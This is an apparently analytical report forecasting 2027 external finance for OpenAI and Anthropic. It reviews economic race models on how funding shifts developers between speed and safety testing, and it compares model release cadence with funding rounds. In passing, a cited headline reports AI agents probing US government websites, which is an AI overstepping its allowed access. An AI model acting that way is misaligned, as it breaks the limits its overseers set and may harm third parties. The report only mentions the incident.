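| Anthropic lists before OpenAI | 95% | Yes |
| Anthropic is worth at least $2 trillion at the end of the first day | About 60% | No |

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The market scores 0.22 on the five questions about the listing date, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Most of the error comes from its price of 88.5% for a listing by the end of October. However, the five questions all depend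 on one date, so this is closer to one mistake than to five. The market was also right that Anthropic would list in 2026 and before OpenAI.

The valuation market did worse. Its traders gave about an 85% chance that the offer price would value Anthropic between $1.75 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but the actual price valued it at $1.5 trillion. They had staked only about $25,000, too little to attract many well-informed traders.

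Expectations for the listing kept moving until the shares traded.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's expected or actual value |
|---|---|
| Mid-August, among shareholders | $2 trillion |
| October, after the slowdown in growth | About $1.5 trillion |
| 10 November, at the official price range | About $1.25 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| 18 November, at the final price | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $2.01 trillion |
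| 19 November, end of the day | About $1.75 trillion |

For a few hours, Anthropic traded at the $2 trillion valuation that some shareholders had expected in August, but it didn't raise money at that price. A forecast of external finance should use the price at which the company sells its shares, which in this case was a quarter below the opening price.

Companies' own forecasts are also judgments, and they have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. OpenAI underestimated how much cash it would burn. In December 2025, Anthropic expected its revenue run rate to reach as much as $26 billion in 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025), but it passed $30 billion by early April. Anthropic's forecast of second-quarter revenue was only 6% too low, but it covered a much shorter period and was made during the quarter.

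Analysts' forecasts of Anthropic's 2027 revenue are fairly close together. The brokerage Citizens expects it to rise from $52.5 billion in 2026 to $137 billion in 2027, according to *Die Mega-Bullen sind los* (2026). Needham expects growth of more than 150%, which would bring revenue to over $130 billion. William Blair put the listing price at nine times 2027 sales, which implies sales of about $165 billion, or $140 billion if the firm first subtracted Anthropic's cash from the company's value.

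The analysts could all be wrong even though they agree, since they read the same prospectus and probably one another's reports. Their figures for 2026 fit the most recent trend. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion through September, so a total of $52.5 billion for the year leaves $19.3 billion for the fourth quarter. That is 14% more than in the third quarter, or growth of about 4.5% a month. Some observers expect a stronger end to the year. Zvi thinks Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 model will produce an impressive quarter. He also quotes a commentator named Charles, who had bet that the run rate wouldn't grow tenfold in 2026 and in October gave himself about a 30% chance of winning. Tenfold growth would bring the run rate to $90 billion by the end of December, while growth of 4.5% a month would bring it only to $81 billion.

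### What the 2027 forecast counts

The forecast below covers external finance for OpenAI and Anthropic in deals that close between 1 January and 31 December 2027. It uses the same counting rule as the 2026 totals, so the result becomes final on 30 March 2028. A few additions settle doubtful cases:

1. Count credit lines only when the company draws on them.
2. Leave out leases, and borrowing by companies that build or buy capacity for the two developers.
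3. Leave out payments on earlier promises. If Nvidia pays the rest of its $30 billion to OpenAI in January 2027, that money still belongs to 2026.
4. Where there is no filing or company announcement, accept press reports graded "likely" or better.

### OpenAI in 2027

All three cases start from OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue. With a planned cash burn of $40 billion, its total spending would be $145 billion. That total includes operating costs, equipment and prepayments, which the reports don't separate. The calculation assumes that OpenAI repays no debt and that customers pay in the year they buy.

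OpenAI could get through 2027 without raising more money. In 2026 its investors committed $92 billion more than it expected to burn that year, not counting any cash it already held. After burning $40 billion in 2027, it would have at least $52 billion left once investors had paid in full. If OpenAI keeps to its five-year total of $278 billion, it will burn $193 billion from 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The $52 billion would then run out before the end of 2028, which is consistent with the Financial Times report that the March money could be gone that year.

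OpenAI's external finance in 2027 therefore depends mainly on whether it lists its shares. It had planned to list in autumn 2026 but postponed, citing public concern about the risks of AI, and its executives now suggest 2027. Polymarket gave a 46% chance of a listing by 30 June 2027, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Secures $15B Funding at $1.25T Valuation Amid Anthropic IPO Buzz*. A reasonable guess for the end of 2027 is 65%, which allows for the extra six months and for how far Polymarket's expected date for Anthropic's listing was too early.

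The central case assumes that OpenAI raises $75 billion in a listing, as much as SpaceX raised in its own. That would be 6% of OpenAI at its November valuation. Selling 7%, as Anthropic did, would raise $88 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI considered raising at least $60 billion in early talks about a listing.

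In the low case, OpenAI waits until 2028 to go public and raises $20 billion privately. In the high case, it goes public in 2027 and again burns 80% more than planned, as in 2026, because it spends more on compute. It also adds $60 billion to its cash, about what it plans to burn in a year after 2027. This case is quite plausible because OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and another tripling would bring that to $150 billion in 2027, more than its whole planned budget.

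### Anthropic in 2027

Anthropic's costs take more work to estimate, because it has published its contracts but no forecast of its spending. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- **Contracted compute, $82 billion:** Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027 and an average of $117 billion a year after that. Calendar 2027 includes three quarters of the first period and one quarter at the later average.
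- **Short-term compute, $20 billion:** Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and continues at that pace. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company as expecting its use of short-term compute to increase in the near term, so this could easily be too low.
- **Other operating costs, $30 billion:** Staff, partners' fees and other items cost about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, after leaving out compute and the roughly $3.1 billion of charges that Anthropic excludes from its adjusted results. That is $18 billion a year, and it should grow with sales.
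- **Equipment and prepayments, $21 billion:** New Street expects Anthropic's capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 in 2030. Steady percentage growth would add 2.8 gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic pays upfront for 20% of that, at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt.
- **Revenue, $137 billion:** This is Citizens' forecast.

The forecast again assumes no debt repayments. It may also count some equipment twice, since Anthropic's contracts may already include it. The compute and equipment lines add up to $123 billion, which can be checked against Anthropic's past spending. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute through September 2026, and about $12 billion more in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to $31 billion. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would almost exactly match the forecast for 2027.

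Spending exceeds revenue by $16 billion, which Anthropic could cover from the roughly $237 billion it held after its listing. In the low case, it pays the whole amount from savings. In the central case, it keeps its cash steady because its payments rise so much after 2027. Almost all of the $16 billion could come from Amazon, which had $15 billion left to provide under its financing arrangement at the end of June. According to Amazon's filing, as quoted by AllMind, this money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the arrangement lasts for 30 months after a listing.

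The high case triples short-term compute to $60 billion and assumes the extra capacity goes to research that brings in no revenue that year. Anthropic would then need $56 billion to keep its cash steady. It could get that from Amazon's $15 billion and the $42 billion of notes it can issue to Broadcom, but the notes carry 9% interest, so it would have good reason to spend its own cash first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) notes that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Needing this much at short notice would therefore mean that it had seriously underestimated demand or its research needs.

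### The result

| Billions of dollars, 2027 | OpenAI low | OpenAI central | OpenAI high | Anthropic low | Anthropic central | Anthropic high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 145, with equipment | 145, with equipment | 177, with equipment | 132 | 132 | 172 |
| Equipment and prepayments | Included above | Included above | Included above | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Debt repaid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
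| Planned rise in cash | −20 | 35 | 60 | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| Receipts from customers | −105 | −105 | −105 | −137 | −137 | −137 |
| **External finance** | **20** | **75** | **132** | **0** | **16** | **56** |

The two companies together raise $20 billion in the low case, $91 billion in the central case and $188 billion in the high case. A reasonable forecaster might put a 5% chance on less than $20 billion and a 15% chance on more than $188 billion. The chance of exceeding the high case is larger because both companies raised far more than they needed in 2026 and could do so again if share prices rise.

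A total near $50 billion is less likely than the range might suggest. If OpenAI goes public, the total will probably be at least $75 billion, and if it doesn't, the total could easily be under $40 billion, so the average of the two cases is an unlikely outcome.

In the central forecast, the companies would raise only about a quarter of what they raised in 2026, but their combined spending would more than double, to almost $300 billion, because customers would pay for most of it. A news report that funding for frontier AI had fallen by nearly three-quarters could therefore be correct in a year when the companies bought far more compute than before.

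The next table changes one assumption in the central case at a time.

| Change | Effect on the $91 billion total |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lists in 2028 and raises $20 billion privately in 2027 | −$55 billion |
| Anthropic buys $60 billion of short-term compute instead of $20 billion | +$40 billion |
| OpenAI burns 80% more than planned | +$32 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue is $109 billion instead of $137 billion | +$28 billion |
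| Anthropic pays its $16 billion shortfall from savings | −$16 billion |

The date of OpenAI's listing affects the result more than any other factor, probably by a wider margin than the table shows. The estimates for higher costs and lower revenue assume that the companies raise new money to cover every extra dollar, but both could use savings instead. Weak revenue could also lower their valuations, so they might need more money when investors were less willing to provide it. A public filing by OpenAI would be more useful for updating the forecast during 2027 than another quarter of revenue figures from either company.

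## How funding can hasten or delay model releases

Investors' money can pay for longer testing or for a faster launch. Economists study the choice between speed and safety with race models, in which competitors gain by finishing first and can go faster by taking more risk. These models help explain why a developer would hurry, although most leave out where its money comes from.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

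Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. There are n teams. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first.
4. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

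A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skipping every precaution can add at most 1 to a team's score, so capability matters more when µ is larger.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

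The table gives the solutions for three levels of information, where x is the winner's capability, Δ is its lead over the second-best team, and k = en − e + 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Chance of disaster when µ is low | Chance of disaster when µ is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ below en | 0 |
| Its own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), for µ below k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
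| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ below e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Suppose the hypothetical developer Larch has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival, Alder, has 0.6, with µ = 1 and e = 1. If neither developer knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and Larch wins with a 50% chance of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, Larch chooses 0.45 and Alder 0.30, and Larch wins with a 55% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, Larch can choose a safety level no higher than 0.3 without risking falling behind, because Alder could score 0.6 by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

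Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these results.

| Teams | µ | e | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

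Risk falls as capability becomes more important, and it usually rises with the number of teams. The exception is at µ = 8 when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capability, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners.

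### Where capital enters

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include funding, but assuming that funding raises capability is an easy way to add it. The next table shows the result for Larch and Alder when both capabilities are public.

| What happens | Larch | Alder | Larch's lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new funding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Larch gains 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
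| Alder gains 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both gain 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both double their capability | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 40% |

The same amount of funding makes the race safer if it goes to the leader and more dangerous if it goes to the follower. A new entrant with a capability of 0.8 would have the same effect as funding Alder. Total industry funding is therefore not enough to determine whether competitive pressure rose or fell.

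An experiment with human players also suggests that close rivals matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices built up a risk to the player of as much as 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain these choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also contributed. The participants weren't running AI companies, but the result suggests that a rival's large funding round could make a developer hurry before the rival has spent any of the money.

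In newer economic models, developers choose how to use their resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three labs that divide their compute among research, safety and customers. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs compete, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the single pace that maximized their combined value, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact numbers.

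A lab in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is their monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, the requirement is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab counting only its own third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

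Capital could change several of these terms. If investors fund more labs, N increases, and the requirement rises from 5.0% with two labs to 10.6% with four. A higher cost of capital could raise r. Gan assumes r is 3% a year, but at the 9% that Anthropic would pay on its notes to Broadcom, the requirement for three labs would be about 9.8%.

The effect of higher valuations depends on what investors are paying for. Gan separates the prize for winning from the value each lab keeps even if it loses.

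| Three labs | Compute used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 50% | 75% |
| The prize for winning triples | 95% | 81% |
| The value each lab keeps anyway triples | 8% | 49% |

A lab has more to protect when its valuation is based on a secure business, and more reason to race when it is based on beating every competitor. A single figure such as $1.5 trillion doesn't distinguish between the two.

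*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. Two tied firms earn more by staying at the threshold than by racing forever if the effective disaster rate is above (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is how fast safety advances as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both race. If profits would grow 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, staying at the threshold earns more when the disaster rate is above 5% a year. Even then, racing can remain an equilibrium, because each firm may expect the other to race.

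Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower discount rate favors restraint, which suggests that patient investors help firms hold back. They also find that restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities made the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can see a rival speed up and do the same, which discourages the rival from speeding up in the first place.

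Two other models include investment more directly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes letting each of two players choose how much to invest in safety research. The probability that a system is safe after development time τ would be 1 − e^(−λτ), where more investment raises the learning rate λ. If λ is 0.1 a month, reaching 70% takes 12 months. Doubling λ cuts that to six, so more investment can shorten the wait, although each extra dollar raises λ by less than the one before. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, contains the other model. According to Gan's summary, dividing an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

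A model with a fixed pool can't represent a funding round, because a round makes the pool larger. In Gan's model, compute also grows at the same rate however much the labs raise, and the labs gain nothing from serving customers. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost. The models therefore leave out the pressure on labs to cover their costs.

### From financing to an early release

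Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Most of its revenue depends on use, and according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the company expects this to remain true "for the foreseeable future". If customers use Claude less, revenue falls at once, but many of Anthropic's payments for computing capacity continue. If revenue had been 10% lower in the first half of 2026 and costs had stayed the same, Anthropic's operating loss would have been $2.3 billion instead of $0.7 billion.

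This pressure was greater a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. Fixed costs push a developer to release early mainly when its sales are weak or uncertain.

TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This figure overstates what a delay would cost, because many customers switch from an old Claude model to its replacement. A developer that replaced its main model every three months would earn nearly all its revenue from new models even if they attracted no new customers. A delay costs the developer the extra money customers would have spent on the new model, plus any spending they move to a rival while they wait.

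A new release doesn't guarantee growth, and releasing a model before it is good enough can lose customers. Zvi attributes Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown partly to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

Falling prices give developers another reason to release models quickly. TechCentral.ie cites Morningstar's estimate that the price of processing a given amount of text, at the same level of performance, fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. If the decline was steady, the price fell about 15% a month, and a model released three months late would earn almost 40% less for the same work. Freely downloadable models are also about four months behind the leading closed ones on average, so two months of extra testing could use up half of a leading developer's advantage. Even so, a Morningstar analyst expects total spending on AI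 to hold up after a 90% price cut if use keeps growing at its current pace.

Valuations add pressure because they assume that growth will continue. Anthropic's owners based their hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic's expected value fell by $500 billion in a week that October, after investors saw new financial details, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports. A company selling 7% of itself, as Anthropic did the next month, would raise $35 billion less after such a fall. A low valuation does far less harm to a company that doesn't plan to sell shares for several years.

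### What Anthropic told investors about speed and safety

Anthropic acknowledges several of these pressures in its prospectus. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." Anthropic describes safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns, and says it must share limited funds with compute and staff. The company also warns that its precautions could slow it down compared with less careful competitors.

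CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's admission that if AI begins to build its own successors, new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while accepting that capability could outpace safety.

Companies have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic decides when to release a model. The statement about its release cadence is stronger evidence, because it describes how the business already works.

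The prospectus also shows the limits of Anthropic's willingness to slow down. Zvi reads it to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. According to Dagens PS, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, it explained that his proposal applied only to future models able to fully automate AI research. The release was therefore consistent with the essay, but only because the proposal put no limit on the models Anthropic was then selling.

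### What investors can demand

Some investors have attached conditions to their money. Amazon made $35 billion, or 29% of OpenAI's March 2026 round, conditional on OpenAI either listing on the stock market or reaching a milestone, reportedly AGI. This gave OpenAI an unusually large incentive to do one or the other until Amazon had paid in full. Neither condition required OpenAI to release a model by a certain date, and because the milestone is undisclosed, outsiders can't tell whether it required a release at all.

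OpenAI's 2024 funding terms let investors ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the company and investors' profits were capped. In September 2025, Weber and Renbarger still described the unfinished restructuring as a real threat to OpenAI's latest valuations. The company completed it the next month and removed the cap. The terms show that investors can push a developer to make a major change by a deadline. They didn't set a release schedule, but removing the cap gave shareholders more to gain from rapid growth.

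The clearest financial incentive to sell quickly is in the notes Anthropic may issue to Broadcom, which would carry a higher interest rate if Anthropic missed certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion, the extra four percentage points would cost it $1.7 billion a year. That is only about 2.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, so the extra interest alone is unlikely to determine when Anthropic releases a model.

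Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power over the company. Zvi notes that Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary voting rights. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders can outvote every outside shareholder.

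KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which has a safety and risk committee. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. But Zvi thinks the trust is there for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

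These arrangements make it hard for investors to replace directors who delay a profitable model, but they don't require directors to delay one. The founders also have a financial interest, since they sold $2 billion of shares in the listing, though they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

Investors without votes can still sell their shares or offer less money in the next funding round. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value Anthropic less because of its public benefit status. Google and Amazon also have influence as Anthropic's suppliers and resellers. Voting control therefore protects a developer best when the developer has enough cash to ignore its share price and enough suppliers to replace one that becomes difficult.

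### How capital can slow a release

Suppose Larch enters January with the $145 million it had left at the end of its first year. It has a new model that would raise its monthly revenue from $100 million to $150 million, but it wants to test the model for three months first. Larch spends about $182 million a month, $82 million more than it earns, so it would run out of money in late February. If it raises another $500 million, it can complete the tests and still have about $400 million at the start of April.

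Waiting would still cost Larch $150 million in sales, and more if customers left for a rival. The new money lets Larch afford to wait but doesn't reduce this loss. Another funding round therefore helps a developer near bankruptcy much more than it helps one that already has plenty of cash.

Anthropic had roughly $237 billion in reserve after its November listing. If a delayed model cost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be $3.4 billion, or 1.4% of those reserves. Anthropic could easily afford this, so if it hurries a release, it probably fears losing its position rather than running out of money.

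Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back a new model while they had large reserves or commitments. Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay shows that the company will sometimes give up speed, though preventing theft also protects its own business. Dagens PS reports that OpenAI stopped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Neither case proves that the company would have acted differently with less money.

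Capital can also slow a race by narrowing it to fewer companies. In Gan's model, two competing labs use 11% of their compute for research, three use 50%, and four use 95%. A small group should also find it easier to negotiate and notice when someone breaks an agreement. Six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and outside audits, but not to any limit on speed.

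Labs still need an agreement when they have fewer rivals. In Gan's model, two labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under a common rule. If one of three labs slows down alone to the pace such a rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. If all three labs instead raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

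Funding is also less concentrated than it looks from the venture totals, because Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for their own models and Chinese developers are raising more each year. Investors would have to withdraw from many of these companies before only two serious rivals remained.

A high valuation gives a developer more to lose from a visible failure. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price after an accident would cost shareholders $150 billion, more than two years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned investors it might not find enough insurance for a catastrophe. Caution can even help a company's image. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could pay off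 in the long run. Anthropic raised money at more than twice its previous valuation the next month, though its rapid sales growth explains the increase better than the withheld model does.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports part of this argument. It finds that competition should encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accidents, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. For example, a model that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product. But it also argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, where the commercial benefit is much less clear.

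According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug companies race to bring medicines to market but rarely cut safety testing, because regulators can reject a drug, patients can sue and doctors prefer proven products. AI developers face few such checks, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, spread thinly or hard to trace. It also warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors.

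### When each effect wins

A developer focused on its own finances should test for another month if

reduction in the chance of failure × developer's loss from failure > cost of waiting

The cost of delaying a release includes lost sales, customers who leave for good and any risk of running out of money. Suppose a month's delay for testing costs $1 billion and a failure would cost the developer $150 billion. Testing is worthwhile for the developer if it reduces the chance of failure by at least 0.67 percentage points. If outsiders bear most of the harm and the developer would lose only $15 billion, testing has to reduce the chance by at least 6.7 points.

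Funding can change both sides of this comparison, so its effect depends on the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Funding favors waiting if | Funding favors haste if |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | It goes to a clear leader | It helps a close follower or a new entrant |
| How the developer uses it | It stays in reserve or pays for testing | It supports fixed contracts that need fast sales growth |
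| Investors' terms | Payment has no deadline and investors can't replace the board | Payment depends on a milestone, a listing or revenue |
| The next funding round | The developer can do without one for years | The developer needs one soon, at a high valuation |
| The basis of the valuation | A business that would survive a rival's success | Winning most of the market |
| The cost of a failure | The developer pays most of it, and soon | Other people pay, or nobody can trace the cause |
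| Rivals' behavior | They accept the same limits, and others can check | They can speed up unnoticed |

The first four circumstances are partly visible in accounts and contracts. The others depend on what investors believe, how courts assign blame and what rivals do, so even complete financial records aren't enough to tell whether a developer will hurry a release.

Funding's effect on release timing can also change as a developer spends the money. Anthropic has enough cash to absorb a long delay now, but the payments due under its contracts rise steeply from October 2027. If sales grow quickly, its reserves will still cover a delay; otherwise, it will have to draw on them just as a new model becomes more valuable to it.

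## Evidence on release speed and safety testing

Release dates, reports of testing and changes to safety policies are more direct evidence of haste than company accounts. Evidence that funding caused the haste is strong if a developer changed its behavior soon after its funding changed, an insider or document connects the two, and a similar developer without new money didn't change in the same way. It is moderate if an insider or document gives the reason but there is no comparison, and weak if only the timing fits. The public evidence from 2023 to 2026 includes nothing strong about funding, but some moderate evidence about competition.

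The effect of investment on release speed is hard to separate from other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic use several times as much compute each year as the year before, which lets them train and test more models. Investors paid for some of that compute, so funding can speed up releases without putting developers under competitive pressure. Less testing of each model is therefore a better sign of that pressure than more frequent releases.

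AI also does a growing share of the research. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026, according to a paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

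Customers give developers a reason to release models quickly, even without pressure from investors. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from recent models. National rivalry affects every American developer, including those that raise no money. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

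Governments can also change release dates directly. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer, and that American officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

### How often the companies release models

Whether releases have sped up depends on what counts as a release. The simplest rule is to count only whole version numbers and date each one from the first day ordinary customers could use a model with that number.

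| Developer | Versions | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 (September 2026) | 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (March 2023), 2 (July 2023), 3 (March 2024), 4 (May 2025), 5 (June 2026) | 4, 8, 15, 13 |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023), 2 (December 2024), 3 (November 2025), 4 (October 2026) | 12, 11, 11 |

By this rule, OpenAI sped up, Anthropic slowed down and Google hardly changed. But the rule misses important models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5. A broader rule counts every new version:

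1. Count a version once, when customers can first use any model that carries its name. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o count as new versions, but another size of an existing version, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't.
2. Leave out models that only selected organizations can use.
3. If a company releases two versions in the same week, count them as one.

| Period | OpenAI versions | Average gap | Anthropic versions | Average gap |
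|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 2 | | 3 | |
| 2024 | 2 | 183 days | 2 | 183 days |
| 2025 | 6 | 61 days | 4 | 91 days |
| January to September 2026 | At least 5 | 55 days | At least 6 | 46 days |

OpenAI's releases increased most in 2025, while Anthropic's became more frequent in both 2025 and 2026. Google released two versions in 2024 (Gemini 1.5 and 2) and two in 2025 (2.5 and 3). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. The rule counts these four models as one version.

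Google raised no venture funding, and its releases stayed steady in 2025, while releases sped up at the two companies that did raise it. This comparison is weak evidence that venture funding speeds up releases, because Google had plenty of its own money throughout and may use version numbers differently.

The next table sets the dates of large funding events beside the nearest versions.

| Funding event | Last version before it | First version after it |
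|---|---|---|
| SoftBank pays OpenAI $22.5 billion, 26 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, 15 days earlier | GPT-5.3, 41 days later |
| Anthropic raises $30 billion, 12 February 2026 | Claude 4.6, 7 days earlier | Claude 4.7, 63 days later |
| OpenAI closes its $122 billion round, 31 March 2026 | GPT-5.4, 26 days earlier | GPT-5.5, 23 days later |
| Anthropic raises $65 billion, 28 May 2026 | Claude 4.8, the same day | Claude 5, 12 days later |
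| Anthropic lists its shares, 19 November 2026 | Claude 5.2, 10 days earlier | None by 30 November |

There is no consistent pattern. The new money also can't have paid for most of these models, because a model takes months to develop. For example, Fable 5, Anthropic's first Claude 5 model for the general public, came out 12 days after the company announced its $65 billion round, but Anthropic had had a model of the same class since February.

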